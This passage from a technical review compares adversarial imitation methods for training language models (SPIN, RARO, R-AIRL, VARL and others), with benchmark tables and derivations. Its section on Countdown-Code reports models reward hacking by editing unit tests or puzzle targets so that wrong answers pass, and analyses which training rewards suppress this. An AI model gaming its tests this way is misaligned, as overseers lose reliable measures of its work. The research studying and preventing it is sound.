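Li and colleagues tested the methods on 50,000 UltraChat examples with five random seeds. The next table shows their average scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks after three rounds.

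| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.24 | 63.16 | 72.91 |
| SFT | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 |
| SPIN | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 |
| SPACE | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 |
| SPIF | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 |

SPIN did no better than ordinary SFT, scoring within 0.2 points of it on every model. SPIF beat SFT by 1.8 points on the smallest model and 0.7 on the largest. On GSM8K, SPIF raised Qwen3-4B's score from 84.91 to 88.55, while SFT raised it to 85.67 and SPIN to 86.31. These gains are smaller than those on Zephyr, perhaps because the models had less to learn from UltraChat. Removing the last term from the loss lowered SPIF's average on Qwen3-4B by 0.6 points, mostly because of one benchmark.

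The gradients help explain SPIN's instability. Their size fell from near 10,000 to about 0.0001, while SPIF's stayed between 10 and 100. A logistic loss produces almost no gradient once the gap between real and generated answers is large, so the collapse suggests that the model soon learned to separate the pairs very easily, not that the answers had become identical.

SPIF's scores levelled off after the third of six rounds. Imitation should reach such a limit, since self-play can't further improve a model that already matches the real answers. Chen and colleagues likewise note that a fixed set of real answers limits SPIN's performance.

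### Correct answers labelled as fake

SPIN treats every generated answer as the worse one. Li and colleagues object that, for many prompts, the model's answer is about as good as the reference or better, so the training signal is wrong.

Sometimes the model's own answer deserves to be labeled worse than the real one. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model in the 2024 experiment probably made up the exact percentages it gave. The real answer listed buses as historically the most popular choice, with a caveat about having no current data.

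The SPACE paper includes a less favourable example. The prompt contains a news story and asks which song the singer Liam Payne dedicated to his grandfather. After one round, the model named the right song and added a correct detail from the story, but the next round would label such an answer as fake. Two rounds later, the model's answer matched the reference word for word. Its earlier answer was already correct, so in this case the model learned the reference's wording.

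The usual defence of SPIN is that its penalties on correct generated answers cancel out at equilibrium. Suppose the correct answer, A, appears in 70 per cent of real samples and 50 per cent of the model's samples, and the rest give B. A real A is then paired with a generated B in 35 per cent of pairs, which raises the probability of A, and a real B is paired with a generated A in 15 per cent, which lowers it. The remaining pairs contain identical answers and have no effect, so SPIN raises the probability of A overall. Once the model also gives A 70 per cent of the time, each kind of mixed pair makes up 21 per cent of the total, and their effects cancel.

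This defence works for answers the model gives too rarely. If the model is correct 90 per cent of the time, a generated A loses to a real B in 27 per cent of pairs, while a real A beats a generated B in only 7 per cent. SPIN therefore makes the model less accurate. The balance also requires many samples. With one reference per prompt, a correct answer in different words may never appear on the real side, and nothing offsets its penalty unless the model generalises from other prompts.

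SPACE and SPIF don't solve this problem, because they use the same labels. T-SPIN reduces it slightly by favouring the latest generated answers over the initial model's, but gives this preference only a tenth of the weight. A separate discriminator has the same problem if its training labels all generated text as fake. Even an optimal discriminator gives a correct answer a lower score when the generator overproduces that answer.

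SGALM handles individual answers differently because its standardised rewards compare generated answers with one another rather than with a reference. A correct answer can therefore still gain probability, but this depends on whether the discriminator has learned to recognise more than the reference's style.

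## A critic that compares each answer with an expert's

SPIN and its successors score an answer by the probability that the model assigns to it, but that probability is hard to compute for a model that reasons before it answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, November 2025; ICML 2026) uses a critic to score answers instead. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), trains a model to reason using only questions and expert answers. "Relativistic" means that the critic compares the model's answer with the expert's answer to the same question.

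### Why hidden reasoning calls for a separate score

Write q for the question, z for the reasoning and a for the expert's answer. The probability of that answer is

p(a | q) = Σ_z p(z | q) · p(a | q, z)

Cai and colleagues allow 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Even with only two choices per token, the sum would have more than 10⁶¹⁶ terms.

However, sampling can estimate such a sum. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) rewards each sampled trace with p(a | q, z), the probability that the model gives the reference answer after that reasoning. The average of this reward is p(a | q). Likelihood training uses the logarithm of p(a | q), which is harder to estimate because taking the logarithm of the mean over a few traces gives a value that is too low on average. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, therefore maximise a lower bound. Suppose half of the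 traces give the expert's answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The true log-probability is −0.693, the bound from one trace is −1.204, and the bound from two is −0.949. On mathematics problems, maximising the bound worked as well as training with a verifier.

So the size of the sum doesn't by itself require an adversarial game. A better reason to use one is that both methods reward a trace only for making one exact text likely. That works for a short numerical answer but not for a poem, because any particular poem has a tiny probability whatever plan comes before it.

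RARO's derivation starts from the same KL-penalised problem as SPIN, with the solution p_new(a) = p_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z for a score r(a) and a penalty of strength β. SPIN solves this equation for the score, but that requires p_new(a), the sum over traces. Cai and colleagues instead ask which score would make the expert answers most likely under p_new. The log-likelihood contains r(a)/β and −log Z, and the derivative of log Z is an average over the generator's own answers. The gradient for the score's weights is therefore

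(1/β) · ( E_expert[∇r(a)] − E_gen[∇r(a)] )

Both averages need only sampled answers, not their probabilities. In the two-output example, the gradient at the start raises A's score with a weight of (0.7 − 0.5)/β and lowers B's with the same weight. The gradient is zero when the distributions match.

As in GAIL, training alternates between this update and a policy gradient step on the generator. The formula assumes the generator has fully adapted to the current score, so taking one step at a time is an approximation.

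### When single verdicts become noise

The score could come from a discriminator that reads one answer, reasons about it and labels it "expert" or "policy", where "policy" means the generator. The discriminator gets a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the generator gets a reward of 1 when the discriminator labels its answer "expert". Cai and colleagues show that these rewards follow from the gradient above if r is the probability of the label "expert".

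The discriminator becomes less useful as the generator improves. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which the expert always gives and the generator gives 95 per cent of the time. When the discriminator reads a correct answer, the chance that it came from the expert is 1/1.95, or 51.3 per cent. The label "expert" is right only slightly more often than "policy", so the discriminator has little to learn from and its labels can become close to guesses. If it guesses on 16 correct samples, about eight get a reward of 1 and eight get 0. The update reinforces half of them and suppresses the other half, although they are equally good.

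This noise comes as much from the yes-or-no verdict as from judging answers one at a time. Bou and colleagues also judge answers one at a time, but they reward the generator with the discriminator's probability instead of a verdict. In the example, an ideal discriminator of this kind would give every correct answer 0.513 and every wrong one 0. Its accuracy would be only 52.5 per cent, but its scores would still separate right from wrong. Similarly, in their multiplication experiment, the discriminator's accuracy approached chance while its scores remained higher for answers with smaller errors. The generator's final accuracy was about one point higher than with a verifier.

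This solution is hard to apply to a discriminator that reasons, because the probability of its verdict is a sum over all the reasoning it might write. RARO therefore has to sample a verdict. Bou and colleagues avoid the problem by having their discriminator answer with a single token and no reasoning.

### Pairwise verdicts and ties

RARO's critic receives the question, the expert's answer and the generator's answer, but not the generator's reasoning. It writes its own reasoning and then picks one of the answers or declares a tie. With ℓ for the verdict, the rewards are

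R_critic = 1[ℓ = expert's answer] + τ_crit · 1[ℓ = tie]

R_gen = 1[ℓ = generator's answer] + τ_gen · 1[ℓ = tie]

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues set τ_crit to 0.55 and τ_gen to 0.6:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
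| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Generator's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

If the critic is 80 per cent sure which answer is the expert's, picking that answer gives it an average reward of 0.8, which is more than the reward for declaring a tie. If it is only 52 per cent sure, declaring a tie gives the higher reward. The critic therefore does best to declare a tie whenever its confidence is below 55 per cent.

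Suppose the generator writes four answers to a question, two correct and two wrong. The critic declares the correct ones tied with the expert's answer and picks the expert's answer over the wrong ones. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, and subtracting the mean leaves +0.3 for each correct answer and −0.3 for each wrong one. If all four are correct, every reward is 0.6 and the update is zero. Allowing ties therefore means that equally good answers produce no update, instead of an update based on random rewards.

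The likelihood derivation covers only the discriminator that judges one answer at a time, so only experiments support pairwise comparison and ties. Allowing ties also means the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two roles' rewards add up to 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict. A critic that can't tell the answers apart therefore has an incentive to call a tie instead of learning to distinguish them.

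The same model acts as generator and critic, and each update uses a batch containing both answers and verdicts. The two roles have equal weight in the loss on Countdown, while on DeepMath the critic has eight times the generator's weight, presumably because checking advanced mathematics is harder than checking a sum. Half of the critic's pairs come from a replay buffer of earlier answers, which keeps it from forgetting how to recognise them.

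### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poetry

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which have no special training in reasoning. In each Countdown puzzle, the model must write an expression that combines four integers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 published poems by human poets. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem, and the model had to write its own poem from that prompt.

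The table shows percentage accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one. In "Rationalization", the starting model writes an explanation for each expert answer, and SFT trains on both. RL-Logit rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more likely.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry win rate, 7B model |
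|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Rationalization | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO, best round | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RL-Logit, best version | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Training with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94 per cent of the improvement that training with a verifier gave. On DeepMath, it achieved 55 per cent with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 60 per cent with the 7-billion one. The claim in Cai and colleagues' lay summary for ICML that RARO came close to training with a verifier fits Countdown much better than DeepMath, where the gap at 7 billion parameters was 8.7 points.

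The Countdown model learned to search by trying one combination after another. Asked to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, it found 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt, though it repeated several combinations and wrongly called 36 and 50 "too low". Its accuracy rose from 33.1 per cent with a reasoning budget of 256 tokens to 61.3 per cent with 4,096, although training had used only 2,048. SFT stayed at 40.7 per cent throughout, so RARO did worse than SFT when the budget was very small. Scaling the model up to 3 billion parameters didn't help on this task. RARO's accuracy fell to 49.7 per cent and that of verifier training to 53.5 per cent, and both got worse as training continued.

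Bou and colleagues ran a related test, Countdown-Code, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes its expression into a small program. The model scored 71.8 per cent when trained against a discriminator of its own size, 14 points lower than with verifier training. With a 32-billion-parameter discriminator, it scored 87.8 per cent, two points higher than with verifier training. RARO came within 3.3 points of verifier training without using a larger model, so reasoning and pairwise comparison may partly make up for a small discriminator, but the puzzles and models differ too much for a firm conclusion.

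Iterative DPO works much like SPIN. On Countdown, it started from the SFT model's 40.7 per cent and scored 40.4, 32.5 and 32.2 per cent in its three rounds. Countdown puzzles often have several solutions, so SPIN's problem with correct generated answers arises here too. RARO's critic, by contrast, can label two correct expressions a tie. Iterative DPO did not decline on every task. On poetry, the 3-billion-parameter model's score, as graded by GPT-5, went from 58.7 to 57.1 and then to 69.8 out of 100.

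RL-Logit did well on DeepMath but hardly improved the poems. One of its two versions multiplies the log-probability of the expert's answer by 0.1 and sets a floor of −1. A 100-token poem scores above that floor only if its tokens have an average probability above about 0.90. Nearly every trace must have earned the same reward of −1, leaving this version almost nothing to learn from. The other version averages over tokens and avoids this problem, so its weak results are better evidence against rewarding the probability of one exact poem.

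RARO's win rate in poetry rose with model size, from 7.8 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 25.0 per cent at 7 billion. The rate would be about 50 per cent if GPT-5, the only judge, could not distinguish the model's poems from the human ones. The gain is large, but the test set had 256 poems, and it is unknown whether human readers would agree with GPT-5's judgements.

### What each component prevents

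Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepMath run. Each accuracy has a standard error of nearly two points.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Failure during training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 | – |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4 | None described |
| No tie verdict | 38.6 | None described |
| No pairwise comparison | 36.9 | The generator's reward varied widely |
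| No critic reasoning | 35.9 | The critic declared a tie every time |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 | The critic's reward swung up and down, then it always declared a tie |

The reward scheme explains why the critic defaulted to ties when it couldn't reason. Judging advanced mathematics without working through it is very hard, and a critic that picks the expert's answer less than 55 per cent of the time gets more reward by always declaring a tie. The generator then receives a reward of 0.6 for every answer, which gives it nothing to learn from.

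Without the replay buffer, severe swings began after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues suggest that the generator cycled through tricks the critic had forgotten, until the critic broke down and returned only ties.

Ties were also common with the full method, making up about 70 per cent of verdicts after roughly 150 steps. The method's final accuracy on test questions was only 41.3 per cent. Unless it did much better on the training questions, many of those ties must have involved wrong answers, so the critic often could not tell a wrong answer from the expert's.

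The accuracies probably understate the failures. For every version, Cai and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the best validation score, so if a run collapsed late, its reported accuracy comes from before the collapse. Even the version without critic reasoning scored six points above the starting model, although constant ties provide no training signal. It may have learned something before the ties became constant, or only improved its answer format.

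The evidence is strongest that the replay buffer and critic reasoning help. Removing either lowered the score by about two standard errors, if the scores are independent, while removing the tie option lowered it by only one. The exact values of the tie rewards mattered little. Validation accuracy was 41.1, 42.0 and 40.7 per cent with τ_crit at 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60, and lowering τ_gen from 0.6 to 0.2 reduced it by 1.2 points.

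### Oscillation and cost

Training was stable on Countdown and DeepMath but not on poetry, where the rewards of the 7-billion-parameter generator and critic rose and fell repeatedly. The validation score also fluctuated but trended upward. Cai and colleagues compare this with image GANs, in which a powerful discriminator can come to rely on temporary quirks of the generator. They leave open whether the swings are harmful or reflect that many styles of poem are equally good.

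The tie reward, τ_crit, may have contributed. It was 0.5 for poetry instead of 0.55, and a critic that picks the likelier answer gets an average reward of at least 0.5. Declaring a tie therefore never had a higher expected reward than picking the likelier answer. This removed the incentive to declare ties, which should stabilize the game near equilibrium. Cai and colleagues don't report a poetry run with a higher τ_crit, so this explanation is a guess.

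The poetry critic's reasoning is also hard to interpret. In one printed example, it calls a poem an "abstractus timeframe-filled poem" and gives no clear argument for its verdict. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's preferences can change greatly between training steps and that they can't extract a stable set of criteria from its explanations.

Because the two roles share one model, a training step takes only moderately longer than with a verifier. It takes 310 seconds instead of 270 on Countdown, and 330 instead of 250 on DeepMath. RARO also needs more steps to reach the same accuracy, because the critic has to learn what to reward.

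### How far the critic acts as an answer checker

RARO uses no verifier program, but on DeepMath it uses the same information as one. Cai and colleagues discard the dataset's worked solutions, so the "expert demonstration" is just the reference final answer. A verifier compares the model's answer with that reference. Whenever RARO's critic scores an answer, it also receives the reference, without a label saying which answer is which, and is prompted to judge which of the two is correct.

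A critic can detect that two answers are identical without any mathematical ability, and its best verdict is then a tie. Suppose it picks the reference with probability c when the answers differ. The generator receives a reward of 0.6 for a matching answer and 1 − c on average for a wrong one, so the advantage of a correct answer is c − 0.4. This is 0.2 for a critic that is right 60 per cent of the time and 0.6 for a perfect one. If the critic is right less than 55 per cent of the time, it does better by declaring every pair a tie, and the advantage disappears. RARO on DeepMath is therefore best understood as training with an answer checker that has to identify which answer is the reference.

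DeepMath is therefore useful for testing the method but doesn't need it, because comparing the answers directly takes less compute and gave higher accuracy. Countdown puzzles, by contrast, can have several solutions, and the critic can check any of them by arithmetic. In one example, it calculated that (45 − 23) + (20/10) is 24 and that the other expression is 87.

The trained critic could often recognise a correct answer without an expert's answer to compare it with. Cai and colleagues had the trained 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath question, then used the critic to choose among them in a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.5 to 68.4 per cent, while the same procedure raised the starting model's accuracy from 44.2 to 50.8 per cent. The gain required a lot of extra computation, because each of the 15 matches used four critic verdicts, each with its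 own reasoning.

The poetry win rate stayed at 25.0 per cent with the same tournament. The critic evidently couldn't pick out the poems GPT-5 would prefer, even though training against it had produced better ones. In *Right in the Right Way*, a discriminator alone failed to raise accuracy on bug fixing, which is another reason for caution about tasks without a simple answer to match.

### Answer matching in another method

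*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which makes the role of answer matching explicit and requires the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. Its discriminator reads one reasoning trace at a time and can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one.

Fanconi and colleagues expected that a discriminator trained to separate expert traces from generated ones would learn style. They therefore count a generated trace as a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's. The negative examples are generated traces with a different answer and expert traces with inserted errors, such as a changed number or a reversed arithmetic sign. Both classes then contain generated text and text in the expert's style, so the label can't be inferred from the source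 alone.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 31 per cent accuracy on GSM8K without answer agreement and 56 per cent with it. The correlation between a trace's reward and its correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the corrupted expert traces barely changed accuracy but made the discriminator better at choosing among several finished answers.

R-AIRL checks whether two final answers agree, which is what a verifier does on GSM8K, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as free of external verifiers. The main difference from RARO is that R-AIRL builds this check into the discriminator's training labels, whereas RARO leaves the comparison to the critic.

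Across three models and three datasets, R-AIRL beat SFT on the expert traces in seven of nine cases when using the best scoring frequency for each. The frequency mattered a great deal. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 85.8 per cent when the discriminator judged only the last token and 38.4 per cent when it judged every token, compared with 70.1 per cent for SFT. Training directly on an outcome verifier reached 89.0 per cent there and beat R-AIRL in all nine cases.

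## What the discriminator attends to, and adding a check for correctness

Fanconi and colleagues changed R-AIRL's training labels because a discriminator rewards whatever separates real samples from generated ones, whether or not it makes an answer better. If the real answers are longer, the generator is rewarded for length. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) raised the same concern about chat models in *Inverse-RLignment*. When real and generated answers come from different sources, word choice and formatting can dominate the learned reward. They therefore used the model's outputs after SFT as positive examples and its outputs before SFT as negative ones. Both sets then share many stylistic features, but the discriminator is never trained on an expert's answer, so its standard is only as good as the SFT model.

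VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), the method in *Right in the Right Way*, keeps the real answers as the standard. It restricts the discriminator's input and uses a verifier, rather than the discriminator, to check correctness.

### Length as a shortcut

A small discriminator makes this kind of shortcut easy to see. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe each answer by eight numbers: its length, another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, and the proportions of several topics in it. Their discriminator, PARED, is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so anyone can read its weights.

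The real answers were 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or children, averaging 532 tokens. The generator was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT on the same responses. When first fitted, the discriminator gave length a positive weight. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it after that first fit, the generator's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By then the discriminator scored the real answer above the generated one in only about 8 per cent of pairs, so it was rating the overlong answers as more expert-like than the real ones. When they refitted it during training, the generator's answers stayed near 648 tokens, and the real answer scored higher in 54 per cent of pairs, close to chance.

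Excluding ties, a judge model preferred the refitted version's answers to the original model's in 85.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58.1 per cent for the frozen version's. When length was removed from the features, the refitted version scored 84.6 per cent and the frozen version 83.7 per cent, so removing the length shortcut worked about as well as correcting for it by refitting.

A discriminator may not be the best use of such features. Rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings directly, with no discriminator, gave 73.8 per cent in the same set-up. With Gemma 3 4B as the generator, however, the direct reward did better than the discriminator, at 75.9 per cent against 61.8.

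A discriminator can also separate two sources well without being good at ranking answers from one of them. In another test, two PARED discriminators, one for each audience, learned to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B. They scored the GPT-5.1 answer higher in 83 and 91 per cent of pairs. But when they picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, the judge preferred their choice to a random one only 58.2 per cent of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar. Reinforcement learning relies on this kind of ranking because it compares a generator's samples with one another.

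### The VARL reward

For a prompt x and an answer y, VARL's reward is

R = v(y) · D(φ(y), x)

Here v(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer y and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is real. The feature map φ converts the answer into the discriminator's input. The game therefore trains the generator to match the real distribution of φ(y), but doesn't constrain anything that φ removes.

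In two of the three experiments, φ only removes the model's reasoning. For stories, φ uses Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to describe the story in up to three sentences under each of five headings: plot, characters, consistency, style, and engagement and originality. The discriminator reads only this description.

Damani and colleagues also tested showing the discriminator the full story instead of a description. The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely during training. A retrained discriminator with one dominant cue would be expected to cause such swings. If human stories are longer, it rewards length until the generated stories become longer than the human ones, and then it rewards brevity. The verifier's reward also ended up lower than with descriptions.

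The descriptions include Gemini's opinions, though, because Gemini is prompted to assess originality and emotional impact. The discriminator therefore partly learns which of those opinions go with human stories. The feature map lets the designer control what the generator imitates, but it also introduces the judgement of whatever computes the features.

The discriminator is a separate copy of the starting model with a classification head, an added output layer that gives D without writing any text. It trains only on answers that pass the verifier, because its score has no effect on answers that fail. If it trained on those too, it could do well just by recognising wrong answers, which the verifier already rejects.

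### Why the reward uses D and not its logarithm

Many adversarial methods use a logarithm of the discriminator's output as the reward. PARED uses log D, and SGALM uses −log(1 − D). Multiplying the reward by a verifier's result changes which of these functions make sense, because every failing answer then gets a reward of exactly 0. The table shows the reward for an answer that passes.

| Function of D | D = 0.2 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
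|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −1.39 | 0 | 4.60 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9.95 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With log D, a correct answer always scores below a wrong one, so the generator would learn to give wrong answers. The second function has the same fault whenever D is below 0.5. The third and fourth are always positive but have no upper limit, so a few answers with very high discriminator scores can dominate an update. Damani and colleagues choose D because it is positive and bounded.

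The average reward is the pass rate times the average of D over passing answers. If the discriminator is ideal, that second factor is

½ − ¼ Σ (p_real − p_gen)² / (p_real + p_gen)

where both distributions are over features and p_gen covers passing answers only. The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero only when the distributions match. In the two-output example with the generator at 0.5, it is 0.083 and the average of D is 0.479.

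VARL can give up some accuracy for a closer resemblance to the real answers. Suppose rewriting a program always passes the tests and gets a D of 0.2, while a small edit passes 60 per cent of the time and gets 0.5. The average reward is 0.2 for the rewrite and 0.3 for the small edit, so the product favours the less accurate strategy. Damani and colleagues argue that the product puts correctness first, but this holds only for individual answers, where one that passes always scores higher than one that fails.

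### Small fixes and varied stories

The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human-written fix, and 500 more for testing. The prompt gave the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the problem and the faulty program, with an instruction to correct the code without rewriting it. The verifier ran the unit tests. Damani and colleagues also counted how many tokens each fix inserted or deleted, because people usually change as little as they can.

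VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the verifier alone reached a similar accuracy, but the model ignored the instruction and rewrote programs from scratch. SFT kept the edits small but hardly improved accuracy.

One faulty Python program sorted a list in a way that left the variable set to None, and it used ^ instead of ** for exponentiation. The SFT model corrected only the operator. The verifier-trained model wrote a new program that computed the wrong quantity. The VARL model corrected both errors and kept the original structure.

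For stories, the real samples were 25,000 highly rated human responses to writing prompts on Reddit. No program can verify a story, so the "verifier" was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which compared each generated story with the human one and passed the generated story if it judged it better. The story experiment therefore tested a combination of two learned judges. The final evaluation used GPT-5.5 with a different prompt, to reduce the effect of the model learning one judge's preferences.

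The win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 per cent under VARL, and was slightly higher after training on the judge alone. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and tone. Over half of the stories from judge-only training had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories. About 30 per cent were overwritten, while almost none from any other source were. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human distribution. Some of the 15 features, including tone and richness of description, also appear in the descriptions that the discriminator reads, so part of this improvement is in properties that VARL trains for.

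### Tests that the model can rewrite

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues designed the third task, from *Countdown-Code* (2026), to measure reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle as two files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other holds the test. The model has to return both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by editing the test to accept anything.

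Damani and colleagues used 15,000 of these puzzles for training and 800 for testing. The real samples came from a teacher model, o4-mini, and 10 per cent of them were examples of cheating. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these samples with SFT, then with reinforcement learning, using a verifier that ran whatever test the model returned. The hacking rate is the share of answers that pass the returned test minus the share that pass the original test.

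When trained with only the verifier, the model soon stopped solving puzzles and rewrote the test instead. Under VARL, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent, nearly as high as when the verifier ran the original test. Cheating increased around step 30 and then almost disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating was common among generated answers, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign of generated text.

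That explains the fall from a high level, but the final rate of about 1 per cent is lower than the theory predicts. At equilibrium, the generator should cheat as often as the real samples do, in 10 per cent of passing answers. If it cheats in only 1 per cent, an ideal discriminator gives a cheat a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91 and an honest solution 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99) = 0.48, so cheating should become more rewarding again. The actual discriminator can't have behaved like this, so the good result depends on its being less than ideal. It may have differed because it also trained on stored samples from earlier rounds, which would have included the cheats from around step 30, or because the generator's cheats looked different from o4-mini's.

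The measure could also miss a model that cheats by changing the puzzle's target. It runs the model's puzzle file against the original test, so the cheat would pass if the test takes its target from that file. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changes the target when trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT. But after SFT on demonstrations that included cheats, their 7-billion-parameter model almost always edited the test, which the measure detects. The VARL solution that Damani and colleagues print leaves both the numbers and the target unchanged.

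Simpler remedies can work when someone can identify the cheating samples. Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the SFT data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning while true accuracy reached about 78 per cent. Reducing the reward whenever a program detected an altered file also worked. VARL doesn't require such a detector, but most of its real samples must be free of cheating.

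### Why the KL penalty failed

A common way to preserve the style of the demonstrations is to run SFT first and then use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its SFT version. Damani and colleagues tried this on the puzzles with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. All three models cheated in more than 96 per cent of answers.

Their explanation is that the penalty works token by token, whereas cheating is a property of the whole answer. An answer that cheats can stay close to the SFT model by reusing most of its wording. This is only part of the reason, because the token-level terms add up to the KL divergence between whole answers. More importantly, the penalty depends on how unlikely an answer was under the SFT model, and SFT had made cheating fairly likely.

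Suppose the SFT model cheats in one answer out of ten, and training makes it cheat every time, in the same ways as before. The KL divergence is then log 10, or 2.3. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, while the reward for passing the test is 1. Even if the SFT model had cheated only once in a thousand answers, the penalty would be 0.07.

The penalty also does not favour honest solutions. At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, every passing answer's probability rises by the same factor, whether or not it cheats. The model has more to gain from cheating, because the same edit to the test works on every puzzle, while each honest solution requires a new search.

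Khalifa and colleagues found that a few bad examples in the SFT data can lead a model to cheat during reinforcement learning. Only about 1.2 per cent of their SFT samples contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in almost none of its answers after SFT, but in 96 per cent by the end of reinforcement learning. It didn't learn to cheat when it was trained without SFT. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly cheated even after SFT on the same data.

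A much larger penalty might have stopped the cheating, but it would also hold back legitimate improvement. In the story experiment, a stronger penalty limited the gain in win rate, and although it kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones, they were still less human-like than VARL's.

### Multiplying or adding the rewards

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards, so that R = v(y) + D(φ(y), x). This made little difference in bug fixing but gave much worse results on the puzzles.

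A calculation shows why. Suppose that the discriminator gives cheats 0.02 and honest attempts 0.5, and that one honest attempt in five is correct. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Always cheating | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Added | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Multiplied | 0.02 | 0.10 |

If the verifier's score is added to the discriminator's, the model still earns more by cheating, even though the discriminator detects nearly every cheat. With the weights unchanged, honest attempts would earn more only if over 52 per cent of them were correct. Giving the verifier less than 0.6 times the discriminator's weight would also make honest attempts earn more in this example, but the right weight depends on the task. Multiplying the two scores avoids having to choose a weight. The problem is smaller in bug fixing, because small edits look human and can pass the tests.

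Adding a discriminator reward to the task reward can work when exploiting the task reward produces obviously unnatural output. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When it was rewarded only for harmony, it kept repeating a few safe chords, and a KL penalty wasn't enough to stop this. They added a reward of −log(1 − D) from a discriminator that saw the chords but not the melody. The chords became more varied and fitted the melody better. Twelve expert musicians who played with the system reported feeling more in control than with a version trained without the discriminator.

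### Can a discriminator raise accuracy by itself?

Damani and colleagues also trained the bug-fixing model on the discriminator's score alone. Its edits were small, but its accuracy didn't improve. RARO started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gained 13 points on DeepMath without a separate verifier.

Correctness was a useful cue in bug fixing too. The starting model was right about half the time, and the human fixes pass the tests, so a discriminator that could only recognise correct programs would have identified the source 75 per cent of the time. But recognising a correct program requires working out what it does, while the size of an edit is visible at once. Damani and colleagues conclude that the discriminator learned to rely on edit size.

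RARO's critic reasons before giving a verdict and sees the expert's answer, which should both help with the harder task of judging correctness. VARL's discriminator uses a classification head that answers immediately, and it sees one program at a time with no reference fix. The tasks also differ, since a program offers many stylistic cues and a short mathematical answer offers almost none.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, removing either feature left the 1.5-billion-parameter model little better than SFT on DeepMath, which suggests that both matter. But Bou and colleagues got large gains on multiplication with a discriminator that had neither, so these features can't be necessary for every task.

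No experiment tests these differences separately. A direct test would repeat the bug-fixing experiment but show the discriminator the human fix, once with reasoning and once without. Without that test, RARO's result on DeepMath is weak evidence that a discriminator could replace unit tests.

### Does imitation set a ceiling?

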